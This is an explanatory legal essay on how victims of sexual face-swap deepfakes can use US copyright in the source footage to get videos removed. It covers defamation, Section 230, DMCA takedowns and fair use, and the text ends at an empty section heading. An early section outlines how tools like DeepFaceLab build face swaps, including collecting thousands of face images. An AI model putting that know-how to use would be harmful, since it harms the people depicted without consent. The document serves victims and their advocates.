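# Copyright in source footage as a remedy against face-swapped images and videos

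## How is a face-swapped video made, and whose work does it copy?

A face swap is an image or video in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. It is one kind of deepfake, which is a picture, video or sound recording made or altered with artificial intelligence so that someone appears to do or say what they never did. Film-makers have legitimate uses for the technique, but most deepfakes online are sexual, and most of those show people who never agreed to them. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that 98% of deepfakes online are sexual.

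A person who finds her face in a face-swapped video usually wants the video removed, and in the United States copyright has become a common way to do that. Copyright applies because a face swap starts from a video that somebody else usually owns, though it protects only creative works and gives nobody a right in a face. Websites also have more reason to act on copyright complaints (takedown notices) than on privacy or defamation complaints, because a US statute, Section 230, shields them from most claims over what users post but not from copyright claims.

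A face swap combines two sets of material. The source footage is the existing video or photograph that receives the new face, and the performer is the person whose body appears in it. The face images are pictures of the person whose face is inserted. Engineers instead use "source" for the face. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the face the source and the footage the target, while *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) labels the face "src" and the footage "dst", for destination.

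### Where face swapping came from

People were putting celebrities' faces on strangers' naked bodies long before AI. Jessica Klein's 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review* quotes a porn actor who remembers cut-and-paste nudes of Farrah Fawcett from the 1970s. It also quotes a lawyer, Corey Silverstein, whose client found about twenty years ago that someone had put Nicole Kidman's face on the client's body. Fakers worked by hand in programs such as Photoshop. More automated systems appeared between 2004 and 2008, according to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), a survey of the technical literature.

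Modern face-swapped videos date from November 2017, when a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" posted videos that put the faces of Gal Gadot, Scarlett Johansson and other stars on the bodies of porn actors. *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here* (Cole, 2017) brought the videos to wider notice that December. According to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, other Reddit users had built FakeApp by mid-January, which let people without programming skills make similar videos. Reddit shut their forum in 2018, and its members regrouped on MrDeepFakes. In November 2023, Han and colleagues counted about 43,000 sexual videos of some 3,800 people on that site, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. The site closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, then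 tracked three other sites and found more such material there than their models predicted.

Press coverage focused on the celebrities, but the performers whose videos were used had not agreed either. *In Our Own Image* (Zong, 2019) reports that Raquel Roper, whose video a faker used for a swap of Selena Gomez, objected that he had turned her work into something she did not want it to be. There are "at least two people in every deepfake", according to 404 Media's *Laws about deepfakes can't leave sex workers behind*, and the second, whose body appears in the video, almost always earns a living by showing it.

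### How the classic swap works

Most makers on MrDeepFakes used DeepFaceLab, the free program that Petrov and colleagues describe, or a rival called FaceSwap. GitHub disabled DeepFaceLab's code repository in August 2024, but its method is still the clearest to follow.

The maker first collects face images. Guides on the MrDeepFakes forum recommended 3,000 to 15,000 of them for one person, from many angles and with many expressions. Buyers who commissioned videos pointed sellers to the victim's social media accounts or listed her films, and some offered video they had shot at a musician's concerts. Other members shared ready-made collections, called facesets, mostly for free. The maker also looks for source footage in which the lighting and the performer's skin tone and facial structure resemble those in the face images, because a closer match looks better.

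In the next step, extraction, the software goes through the face images and the source footage frame by frame, finds each face, and locates landmarks on it. It uses the landmarks to rotate and scale every face into one standard position, then draws a mask that separates the face from hair, fingers or glasses. The maker ends up with two folders of small, aligned face images, one for each person.

The maker then trains a model with one encoder, E, a network that compresses a face image into a short numerical code, and two decoders, networks that rebuild a face from such a code. Decoder F rebuilds the inserted person's face, and decoder P rebuilds the performer's. Training adjusts all three networks until F(E(f)) is close to f for every image f of the inserted person's face, and P(E(p)) is close to p for every image p of the performer's face. Because both people share one encoder, the code comes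 to represent what their faces have in common, such as angle and expression, while each decoder captures what is particular to one person. Li and colleagues note that a maker has to train a new model of this kind for each pair of people.

To make the swap, which Petrov and colleagues call conversion, the software uses the other person's decoder instead of the performer's. It takes the performer's face p from a frame of the source footage and computes F(E(p)), which is the other person's face with the performer's expression in that frame. It then puts this face where the performer's was, matches the colour to the surrounding skin, blends the edge and sharpens the result. It repeats these steps for every frame of the video.

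Everything outside the mask stays as it was in the source footage, including the body, the room, the movement, the camera angles and the cuts. The sound normally stays too, since none of these steps changes it. Han and colleagues found only 36 videos in the site's "AI Voice" category, which suggests that few makers changed the sound. The source footage is therefore used twice, once as cropped faces for training and once as the whole frames of the finished video.

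A face-swapped video can keep much of the original performer, as happened with a woman whom MIT Technology Review calls Jennifer. In 2023 she ran a new professional headshot through a facial recognition program to see whether it would find porn she had made more than ten years earlier. It returned one of her old videos with a stranger's face on it, and to her it looked as if she were wearing another woman's face as a mask. She knew the video by its garish background. The program had matched her because the swap left her brow, chin and cheekbones recognisable.

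Newer tools need far fewer images of the victim. Many use a ready-made face recognition network to turn a picture of her into a numerical description of her identity, then feed that into a model that works for any pair of people. Han and colleagues found forum members using such tools, some of which were claimed to need only one face image, though members complained about the results on complicated scenes. *ALADDIN* (2026) presents a way to swap faces in one step instead of many with a diffusion model, the type behind most current image generators. *Controllable and Expressive One-Shot Video Head Swapping* (2025) replaces the whole head, including hair, while keeping the video's background and expressions. For copyright, this means the number of face images copied can fall from thousands to one, but the tool still needs a video to put the face into.

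### Fakes that copy less

Nudified images do not need source footage of this sort. The user uploads only an ordinary photograph, and software replaces the clothed body with an invented naked one. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) counts nearly 200 programs that do this. *Kodak to Deepfakes* (Goodyear, 2026) describes how Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, let people undress others in photos in much the same way. The only picture that such an image visibly copies is the uploaded photograph of the victim, from which it keeps the face and often the pose and setting. The body comes from a model trained on other people's pictures. Outsiders can't see which ones, though the forensics researcher Hany Farid told MIT Technology Review that online porn was a "reasonable assumption".

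An image generator can also make the whole picture from a typed description. To depict a particular person, someone first fine-tunes the generator, which means training it a little further on pictures of that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of this kind, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. Of more than 2,000 examined closely, 96% targeted women. Each model can produce any number of new images that need not reproduce an existing photograph, because the copying happened earlier, in the training set.

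The same goes for invented bodies. VICE's *Frankenstein's Monster* describes a hobbyist who trained a generator on about 7,500 images, many of them stills from porn studios. It produced images of naked women who did not look exactly like any real woman, though he admitted that it might occasionally reproduce someone from the training set. A performer who suspects that her pictures were used would have trouble proving it, whereas Jennifer could point to a wall as evidence. Silverstein told MIT Technology Review that identifiable bodies of real performers have become less common in deepfakes in recent years, as makers alter the bodies or generate them.

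### Who owns a recording

Under the US Copyright Act, protection begins when someone fixes an original work, that is, saves it in some lasting form. Nobody has to register the work or add a © notice. A phone video is protected as soon as the phone stores it, and a live broadcast is protected if someone records it as it goes out.

Copyright in a photograph or video first belongs to its author, who is normally the person who chose the framing, light and moment, or who directed the people doing so. Appearing in a picture or owning a copy of it does not give someone the copyright, so a woman may own a framed portrait of herself while the photographer owns the copyright.

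Employment and contracts can change who holds the copyright. The law treats an employer as the author of what its staff create as part of their jobs. A company that hires freelancers for a film can also become the legal author of their work through a signed agreement, because contributions to films are on a short statutory list of commissioned works that can count as "made for hire". A portrait commissioned on its own is generally not on that list, so the photographer keeps the copyright unless he signs it away. Film studios routinely collect signed agreements from everyone on set so that one company holds the copyright in the whole film. Silverstein says that contracts porn actors signed before AI might allow the publisher to use the content with any technology, including technology not yet invented when they signed.

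The copyright owner controls who may copy a work, distribute copies, and perform or display it publicly. Streaming a video to the public counts as performance, and posting a still counts as display. The owner also controls who may make a derivative work, which is a new work based on the old one, such as a translation or a remake. Anyone who uses the work in one of these ways without permission infringes, unless an exception such as fair use applies. Weslow (2026) writes in *Deepfakes, Deep Claims*, a lawyer's guide to the subject, that whoever owns an image, video or audio recording copied to make a deepfake may have a claim.

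A copyright owner can send a takedown notice without registering the work. Before suing over a US work, however, the owner must apply to register it with the Copyright Office and wait until the Office accepts or refuses the application. Lawyers' fees and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss, are generally available only to an owner who registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing the work.

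### A streamer, a photographer and a film

Suppose a woman makes her living by broadcasting live from her bedroom. She sets up the camera herself, and her software records each session. A press photographer has also taken portraits of her at industry events. A stranger downloads a hundred hours of the broadcasts and fifty of the portraits, trains a model on them, and uses it to put her face on a performer in a sex film that a studio released years earlier. He posts the result under the streamer's name.

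| Person | What they contributed | What they own in copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Streamer | Her face, and the broadcasts | The broadcasts; nothing in the portraits or the film |
| Press photographer | The portraits | The portraits, if he is freelance; if he is on a newspaper's staff, the newspaper owns them |
| Performer | Her body and her acting | Usually nothing, if she worked under a standard studio contract |
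| Director and crew | The filming and editing | Usually nothing, for the same reason |
| Studio | Money and organisation | The film, picture and sound |
| Composer or record label | Music in the film | The music, if the studio only licensed it |
| Maker of the swap | Running the software | Nothing in the borrowed material, and no copyright in any part of his video that uses it unlawfully |

Who owns the footage can depend on other facts. If the streamer plays video games on air, the games' publishers own the images on her screen, though the extraction step crops those out and keeps only her face. If an agency employs her and runs the camera, the agency may own the broadcasts. If the performer had filmed the scene herself for her own subscription page, she, rather than the studio, would own the footage.

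The stranger copied material from three owners. He copied the streamer's recordings and the photographer's portraits when he downloaded them and cut out the faces, and he copied the studio's film when he downloaded it and again when he saved the finished video. That video shows the studio's film with an altered face. It contains no frames from the broadcasts and none of the portraits, only a likeness that the model derived from them. Whether the altered film infringes the studio's copyright is a separate question, but the streamer cannot make the studio complain.

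## Why do privacy and defamation claims often fail, and what does copyright offer instead?

A woman in the streamer's position could take legal action against the man who made the video or the websites that show it. Her claim against the man would normally fall under tort law, the part of state law that lets one person sue another for an injury. Several torts protect reputation and privacy, but judges developed them long before face swaps existed, and each one only partly fits a face swap.

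### Suing the person who made or posted the fake

Defamation comes closest. The plaintiff must show that someone passed on a false statement about her to at least one other person, that the statement would harm her reputation in her community, and that the person was at least negligent about whether it was true. In some states she may also have to prove a financial loss. A picture can count as a statement. A convincing sexual face swap falsely asserts that the woman had the sex it shows and took part in making porn, according to *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*. The maker knows this is false, so the plaintiff can meet even the actual malice test for public figures, which requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That test is harder to meet against people who repost a video without knowing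 where it came from.

Some plaintiffs who knew whom to sue have won claims over altered pictures. In *Kiesau v. Bantz* (2004), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a finding of libel over a photograph altered to show a woman exposing her breasts. In *Tharpe v. Lawidjaja* (2014), a federal court in Virginia found sexually altered photographs of a youth soccer coach defamatory. In the United Kingdom, a solicitor who had posted a deepfake of Cheryl Bennett on TikTok agreed to pay her "substantial damages", according to the law firm Griffin Law.

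A label disclosing that an image is fake can defeat a defamation claim. In *Byrd v. Hustler Magazine* (1983), a man sued over a doctored picture in which he seemed to make an obscene gesture. A Florida appeals court agreed that the picture alone would have suggested he had posed for it, but found no false statement of fact because the caption disclosed the doctoring. The name of a site such as MrDeepFakes also works as a kind of label, so a maker who posted only there could raise the same defence.

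George (2024), in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*, argues that the defence should fail because a label describes only how someone made the video, while the realistic picture still purports to show the woman's sex life and damages her reputation. George describes the injury well, since an employer may reject an applicant over a video he knows is fake. But defamation requires a false statement of fact, and a viewer who believes the label has learned nothing false about her. *Byrd* doesn't bind courts outside Florida, so one could still accept George's argument, but a plaintiff can't count on that.

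The defence gets weaker as a video spreads. Someone who reposts it without the label makes the false statement that the original poster avoided, and the law treats a person who repeats a defamatory statement much like its first publisher, provided the reposter was also at fault.

Victims of leaked nude pictures often turn to another tort, public disclosure of private facts, which covers publicity given to true but private information. This claim fails against a face swap because the body is the performer's, so the video reveals nothing true about the woman whose face it shows. If the maker took her face from public broadcasts, that wasn't private either. Many state laws against sharing intimate images without consent have had the same gap. *Dignity and Deepfakes* (Goodyear, 2026) finds that they usually cover only real recordings, though Illinois and some other states have extended theirs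 to altered ones. A performer could have a private-facts claim if the source footage was a private recording that somebody leaked, since it shows her own body and real sex.

False light covers publicity that gives an offensive and false impression of someone, so it seems to fit face swaps. Levendowski, whose 2014 article argued for using copyright against revenge porn, observes that a manipulated nude is entirely false because the victim never posed for it. But some states don't recognise the tort, and the others apply different rules, so the same facts may win in California and lose in New York. The plaintiff usually has to prove actual malice too. Two women sued *Hustler* for publishing stolen nude photographs of them, and federal appeals courts reached opposite results. The Fifth Circuit held that the magazine had falsely represented that one woman agreed to appear in it. Two years later,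 the Sixth Circuit ruled for the magazine because the other woman couldn't show actual malice. A maker of face swaps would rarely win on that ground because he knows the image is fake, though he could still point to a label saying so.

A plaintiff can also sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but she must prove outrageous conduct and severe distress. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court called outrageousness too subjective a test for speech on matters of public concern. A sexual fake of a private person seldom involves a matter of public concern, but judges still set a high bar for these claims. She could also invoke the right of publicity, a person's right under state law to control commercial use of her name and likeness. New York requires that the defendant used the likeness for advertising or trade. California courts have accepted any use to the defendant's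 "advantage", but a man who posts a video to humiliate someone may gain nothing that a court would count as one. The streamer would have a stronger claim against someone who sold the video, particularly since she earns a living from her image.

All of these claims need a defendant whom a court can reach. People who post sexual fakes often hide their names, and some live abroad. To identify the poster, a plaintiff ordinarily has to sue an unnamed person and then ask the judge for permission to demand records from the website. If she wins the case, the court can order the poster to take his copy down, but the order doesn't bind strangers who have already reposted it. For most victims, the quickest way to get a video removed is through the websites that host it.

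### Why the website is usually immune

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it exercised some control over what users wrote. The ruling gave online services a reason not to moderate, and Congress enacted Section 230 the next year partly to remove that incentive. Under Section 230, courts may not treat a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

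Courts have read Section 230 broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a prankster had posted advertisements for shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran complained to the company and later sued it, but the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred his claim. A site therefore doesn't become liable for a defamatory post by learning about it, so it can lawfully ignore a victim's complaint. Goodyear cites two cases closer to this subject with the same result. In *Poole v. Tumblr* (2019), a federal court in Connecticut held the site immune for nude photographs of the plaintiff that a user had posted, and in *Caraccioli v. Facebook* (2017), the Ninth Circuit rejected defamation and privacy claims.

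Section 230's immunity covers only content that others provide, so it doesn't protect a site that writes its own lies about a woman or makes the fake itself. In Goodyear's reading, Section 230 also probably overrides state laws that would force platforms to remove deepfakes on request. Congress can still require removal, as it did for intimate imagery in the Take It Down Act of 2025. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2025).

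### The exception for intellectual property

Section 230 has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Copyright is plainly such a law, and so is federal trademark law, but a trademark claim helps only someone who has used her name or face as a brand, and only against someone who uses it in commerce. It is less clear whether the exception covers the right of publicity, which protects a person's likeness. If it does, many more victims could sue websites without owning any footage.

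Federal appeals courts disagree about this. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the western United States, held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property claims. The judges reasoned that people can view a website in every state, and state laws vary so much that a site could never know in advance where it was immune. The next year, in *Doe v. Friendfinder*, a federal court in New Hampshire disagreed and let a woman's publicity claim go forward after someone posted a fake sexual profile of her on an adult dating site. Most courts outside the Ninth Circuit had rejected its reading, according to *Section 230 Applies to Publicity Rights Claim*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog.

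*Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) turned the disagreement into a split between appeals courts. Karen Hepp, a television newscaster in Philadelphia, learned that a photo taken of her in a convenience store without her knowledge was appearing in advertisements, including one for a dating app on Facebook. She sued under Pennsylvania's publicity statute. Two of the three Third Circuit judges held that "any law" includes state law and that her claim concerned intellectual property, because legal dictionaries classed the right of publicity that way and the Supreme Court had compared it to patent and copyright. Judge Robert Cowen dissented. He thought Congress was unlikely to have blocked most state claims, including state criminal law, and then allowed a vague category that differs from state to state. He also argued that sites would censor more if they couldn't predict their liability. *Can Platforms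 Be Sued*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints long extracts from both opinions.

The result may also depend on which state's law the victim uses. A lawyers' commentary on JD Supra explains that in *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre*, a federal court in New York held that the state's likeness statute protects privacy rather than property, so claims under it fall outside the exception.

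Even the *Hepp* ruling would help few victims of sexual face swaps. The majority stressed that its holding was narrow. Hepp's complaint concerned an advertisement, and the Pennsylvania statute protects only people who have put time, effort and money into the commercial value of their likeness. A newscaster or a popular streamer might qualify, but a schoolteacher probably would not. Goodyear proposes that courts treat the right of publicity as intellectual property and restore its older purpose of protecting dignity, which would let ordinary victims demand removal from websites. Until courts agree, copyright has an advantage because nobody disputes that the exception covers it.

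### Why websites act on copyright notices

The exception only means that Section 230 doesn't apply. A separate law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, covers copyright by adding Section 512 to the Copyright Act. Under its safe harbour, a host doesn't owe damages for infringing material that users post if it removes the material when it receives a proper notice and meets some other conditions. For example, it must name an agent to receive notices and have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It must not knowingly leave infringing material up or profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. A host doesn't have to search for infringing files itself.

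Complying with a notice is voluntary, but a host that ignores one loses the safe harbour and may have to defend a copyright suit, a risk it does not run by ignoring a defamation complaint.

The Supreme Court reduced the risk of liability for hosts on March 25, 2026. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies had sued an internet provider for continuing to serve customers who pirated music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that a company is liable for contributing to someone else's infringement only if it intended the infringement. A plaintiff can show intent by proving that the company encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about an infringement isn't enough, and a takedown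 notice mostly just gives a host that knowledge.

Lawyers disagree about how much the *Cox* ruling matters. An article in The National Law Review argues that its reasoning extends to web hosts and makes the safe harbour less important. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most companies to keep following the DMCA as an extra layer of protection. Suzanne Hengl, a copyright lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, doesn't think the ruling lets platforms ignore notices. *Cox* dealt only with contributory infringement, so a site can still be liable for copying or showing a work itself, or for profiting from infringement that it could control. A porn site that sells advertising beside pirated videos faces more of that risk than an internet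 provider, and a site devoted to face swaps might count as a service tailored to infringement. But an ordinary web host risks less by ignoring a notice than it did before the ruling.

### A takedown notice, step by step

The copyright owner, or anyone the owner authorises, writes to the agent whom the host has named. The Copyright Office keeps a public directory of agents, and many sites offer a form. Section 512, in the U.S. Code's *Copyrights* title, requires the notice to include, in substance:

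- the signature of the owner or the owner's representative;
- the copyrighted work, which for a face swap is usually the source footage;
- the material to remove, with enough detail for the host to find it, which usually means the address of each page;
- the sender's contact details;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner.

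In the streamer's case, the studio owns the film, so a notice about it has to come from the studio or someone it has authorised. That could be the streamer herself, since the representative doesn't have to be a lawyer. If she signed without the studio's permission, she would be making a false statement under penalty of perjury.

The host must then remove the material or block access to it "expeditiously". The statute sets no fixed deadline, and the U.S. Copyright Office's guide *Section 512 of Title 17* says the time allowed depends on the type and size of the service. The host doesn't have to decide whether the sender is right. If it removes a video in good faith and the notice turns out to be wrong, it is generally not liable to the uploader, as long as it follows the rules for notifying the uploader and restoring the video. If a notice is incomplete but identifies the work, the material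 and the sender, the host must try to get the missing information before it can treat the notice as defective.

The host then notifies the uploader. If the uploader does nothing, the video stays down. To contest the removal, the uploader must send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the host removed the video because of a mistake or misidentification. The uploader must also give their name, address and telephone number, agree that a US federal court can hear a case against them, and agree to accept legal papers from whoever sent the takedown notice. Someone who posted a sexual fake anonymously has good reason not to do this.

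If the uploader files a counter-notice, the host forwards it to the person who requested the takedown. The host must restore the video between ten and fourteen business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless that person first reports that she has sued the uploader. The owner of an American work must register it before suing, so an owner who hasn't registered may have to pay the Copyright Office for faster handling or see the video return.

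The sender also gives up some privacy, because the uploader may receive a copy of the notice with her contact details. *Take Down*, a guide for victims from Without My Consent, suggests using a post office box or having somebody else send the notice. Levendowski warns that sites devoted to revenge porn may respond by publishing more about a woman who complains. These sites may also ignore her, particularly if they operate abroad.

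A sender can then ask a search engine to delist the page, which leaves it online but makes it harder to find. The notice is nearly the same but identifies the links to remove. Google says it takes about six hours on average to process a request. It refuses some, for instance if it sees no infringement or thinks the use is fair. It often can't notify the owner of the delisted page because it doesn't know who that is. The duty to restore material after a counter-notice applies only to material that a service hosts for its own users, so a search engine need not restore a link, though Google accepts counter-notices and may restore one. Google sends copies of the requests it receives to Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices based at Harvard.

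Anyone who knowingly makes a false and material claim of infringement must pay for the harm that results when a host relies on it, including legal fees. An uploader who lies in a counter-notice faces the same liability. Critics doubt that this deters abuse of the takedown system.

The sender can also ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena ordering the host to hand over any information it has that identifies the uploader. She doesn't have to file a lawsuit first. She files a copy of her notice, a draft of the subpoena and a sworn declaration that she wants the uploader's identity only to protect rights under copyright law. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena. She can't use this process to get his name for a defamation suit, however strong that suit might be. The host may also have only a throwaway email address for him.

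### What a lawsuit adds

A takedown notice is free because it isn't a court proceeding. The sender vouches for her claim, and the host removes the material to protect itself from liability, without a judge deciding who is right. Copyright registration matters only if the owner goes to court.

A court can do more than a host. It can issue an injunction ordering the uploader to stop, with penalties for disobeying, and it can order even a host in the safe harbour to block access to a particular video or close an account. It can also award money for the owner's losses and the infringer's profits. For a private recording that nobody meant to sell, both amounts may be close to nothing, because copyright damages are based on the value of the work rather than the harm the fake did to the woman in it.

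Statutory damages solve that problem for owners who registered early enough, with awards of up to $150,000 per work if the infringer acted wilfully. Studios that routinely register their films will usually qualify, but a woman who recorded herself on her phone and never thought to register the video usually won't. She can file a smaller claim with the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal within the Copyright Office that can award up to $30,000, but the uploader can refuse to take part. If he has no money, she may never collect even a large award from a federal court.

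## Does putting a new face on someone's footage infringe the copyright?

A copyright claim can legitimately remove a face swap only if the swap infringes someone's copyright. In the streamer's case, the stranger almost certainly needed the studio's permission to put her face into its film, because his video keeps nearly all of the film and adds no commentary on it. But no US court appears to have ruled on a face swap in a suit by the owner of the source footage, so the answer has to come from general copyright law, cases about other altered pictures, and a ruling in Shanghai.

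### The owner's case

The stranger copied the studio's film and performed it publicly by posting his version online. If the performer's face fills a twentieth of the picture on average, the finished video reproduces about 95% of the picture, as well as the soundtrack. The new face also has the performer's expressions.

The studio can also call the video an unauthorised derivative work. The Copyright Act's definition covers any form in which an earlier work is "recast, transformed, or adapted", which seems to include a film with one face replaced. The label rarely decides a case, though. In *Clean Flicks v. Soderbergh* (2006), companies had sold copies of Hollywood films with the sex, nudity and swearing cut out. A federal court in Colorado thought the edited versions weren't derivative works, since the companies had added nothing new, but it still found infringement because they had copied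 and sold the films. A face-swapper who argued that he had changed too little to create a new work would lose in the same way.

Copyright can be enforced even in a pornographic film. The Fifth Circuit held in 1979, in *Mitchell Brothers v. Cinema Adult Theater*, that obscenity is no defence to infringement. Charles Duan, a technology policy specialist quoted in the R Street Institute's *Selling AI-generated fake porn is (probably) a good way to get sued*, expected that the makers of the original video could have a swap taken down. He called it "weird" that the right belonged to them rather than to the person whose face appears.

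### Substantial similarity

An owner who sues must show that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the parts copyright protects. Copying is usually easy to prove when the background and the cuts match, as Jennifer found when she recognised the garish setting of her old video. To judge similarity, courts ask whether an ordinary viewer would recognise the copy as taken from the original, counting only original expression such as framing, lighting, staging and editing. Copyright doesn't protect a pose or a sexual act, so someone who films his own actors in a similar scene and puts a celebrity's face on one of them hasn't infringed the copyright in anyone else's footage, though he has still harmed the celebrity.

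A full-length swap easily meets this test, and the footage doesn't have to be artistic. In 2015 a videographer, Delray Richardson, recorded 42 grainy seconds of the basketball star Michael Jordan breaking up a fight. Eight years later, a hip-hop news site owned by Townsquare Media embedded a social media post containing the whole video and used a still from the video behind its headline. Richardson sued. In April 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, let his claim over the full video go forward, even though he had conceded that he made no meaningful creative choices. FindLaw's *Richardson v. Townsquare Media, Inc* reprints the opinion.

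Using only a short clip doesn't necessarily avoid infringement. Courts excuse copying as *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to count, mainly when viewers would hardly notice or recognise the original. In *Sandoval v. New Line Cinema* (1998), the Second Circuit excused the film *Seven* for showing a photographer's pictures in the background, because they never came into focus. In *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997), it refused to excuse a television show for displaying an artist's poster on a set, although the poster appeared for less than 27 seconds in all. A face swap using ten seconds of a half-hour sex film would be closer to *Ringgold* than to *Sandoval*, because the copied footage is what viewers came to see.

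In the Jordan video case, the trial judge had also dismissed the claim over single stills because one frame is a tiny fraction of a video. The Second Circuit disagreed because Townsquare had chosen the stills so that readers would recognise them. It also pointed out that the Copyright Act lists "the individual images of a motion picture" among the things only the owner may display. A court could therefore treat one frame as a complete work. Ewing (2026), in *Second Circuit Calls Foul On Unauthorized Use of Michael Jordan Video*, concludes that the *de minimis* argument will probably fail whenever a material part of the original is readily recognisable.

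A face-swapped still is therefore likely to infringe if it shows a whole frame. The owner's case gets weaker as the maker alters more of the picture. If the maker crops the frame to the shoulders, replaces the room and reshapes the body, an ordinary viewer may see nothing that came from the film, and the owner may not be able to prove which film the maker used. The lawyer Corey Silverstein has observed that makers who now disguise or generate bodies also make copyright claims harder to bring.

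Courts in California, where much of the US porn industry is based, use a somewhat different test. The Ninth Circuit first compares the protected elements of the two works objectively, then asks whether an ordinary audience would find their overall concept and feel similar. Juries decide this second, "intrinsic" part, sometimes with surprising results. In *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, a jury found that a tattoo by the celebrity tattooist Kat Von D wasn't substantially similar to the photograph of Miles Davis she had based it on. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict, but some of the judges wrote separately to criticise the intrinsic test, and Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) treats this as a sign that the full court may reconsider it. A defendant could tell a jury that a film feels different with a celebrity in it, though that argument is harder to make about a duplicated video than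 about a tattoo based on a photograph.

### What *Warhol* changed

A substantially similar copy is still lawful if it is fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the original; how much of the original the defendant took; and the effect of the use on the original's market or value. The defendant has to prove fair use.

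The modern approach to the first factor comes from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), about the rap group 2 Live Crew's version of "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Supreme Court asked whether a new work is "transformative", meaning that it adds a further purpose or a new meaning instead of replacing the original. It also distinguished parody, which has to imitate a work to mock it, from satire, which mocks something else and whose author therefore needs a reason for borrowing that particular work.

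Over the next two decades, many courts emphasised new meaning and gave less weight to the reason for borrowing. In *Cariou v. Prince* (2013), the artist Richard Prince altered a photographer's portraits of Rastafarians, in some cases by pasting shapes over their faces. The Second Circuit held that 25 of the 30 works were fair use, largely because they looked and felt so different from the photographs. A maker of face swaps could have argued similarly that putting a famous actress's face in a film gives it new meaning.

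*Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) greatly weakened that argument. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith to let it use her portrait of the singer Prince once, as the basis for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made sixteen versions. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 to print a different version, in orange, and Goldsmith got nothing. Warhol had cropped the portrait to the head, straightened it, removed the grey tones and coloured it. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented with the chief justice, thought these changes had turned a vulnerable young man into an icon.

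The other seven justices held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. Both pictures were used to illustrate a magazine about Prince, the Foundation was selling its version commercially, and it had no independent reason for using her photograph. A new meaning wasn't enough by itself. Most adaptations add something, so if any addition made copying fair, owners would lose much of their right to authorise derivative works. The Court ruled only on the 2016 licence and gave no opinion on whether Warhol had infringed by making the pictures.

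### Why the copier needs a reason

The Second Circuit has since turned this into a requirement that every copier justify the copying. In *Romanova v. Amilus Inc* (2025), Jana Romanova had licensed *National Geographic* to publish her photograph of a woman with two pet snakes. A subscription website copied it into an article with nine other pet pictures and remarked that such photography was increasingly common online. The site's owner never answered her lawsuit, but the trial judge dismissed it, reasoning that the article conveyed a different message from the photograph.

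The appeals court reversed that decision. Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article introduced the idea of transformative use, explained that the copying itself must convey the new message, so a remark printed beside the copy doesn't count. Otherwise, he wrote, a book club could send subscribers new novels for a fee and call it fair use because it had noticed a trend in novels about young love. The website also had no reason to copy this photograph except to show it.

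Leval listed reasons for copying that courts have accepted, the clearest of which is comment on the work or its author. Courts have also accepted copying that gives the public useful information or a valuable service, usually when the copy can't substitute for the original. Google was allowed to scan millions of books to make them searchable because it showed only snippets. A Puerto Rican newspaper was allowed to print scandalous photographs of a beauty queen because readers needed to see them to judge whether she deserved to lose her title.

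In the Jordan video case, the same court applied this approach to a whole video. It found the first factor neutral at best for Townsquare, whose article added only a few sentences of comment under a headline ending with the word "Watch". The second factor slightly favoured Townsquare because the video was factual and already public. The third factor did not, because Townsquare could have linked to the video or shown part of it. On the fourth factor, which the court considers the most important, it reasoned that people who could see the whole video on Townsquare's site might have no reason to get it from Richardson. The judges were deciding only whether the case could continue, so Townsquare may still prove fair use with more evidence.

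Trial judges in New York have reached similar results. Debevoise describes a September 2025 ruling against *The Independent*, which had embedded a videographer's news clips in its articles. The articles discussed the events in the clips, not the clips themselves. In another case, a judge ruled against an Instagram account that had cropped a photographer's watermark out of his portraits of rappers and reposted them with hashtags such as #throwback.

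### A sexual face swap

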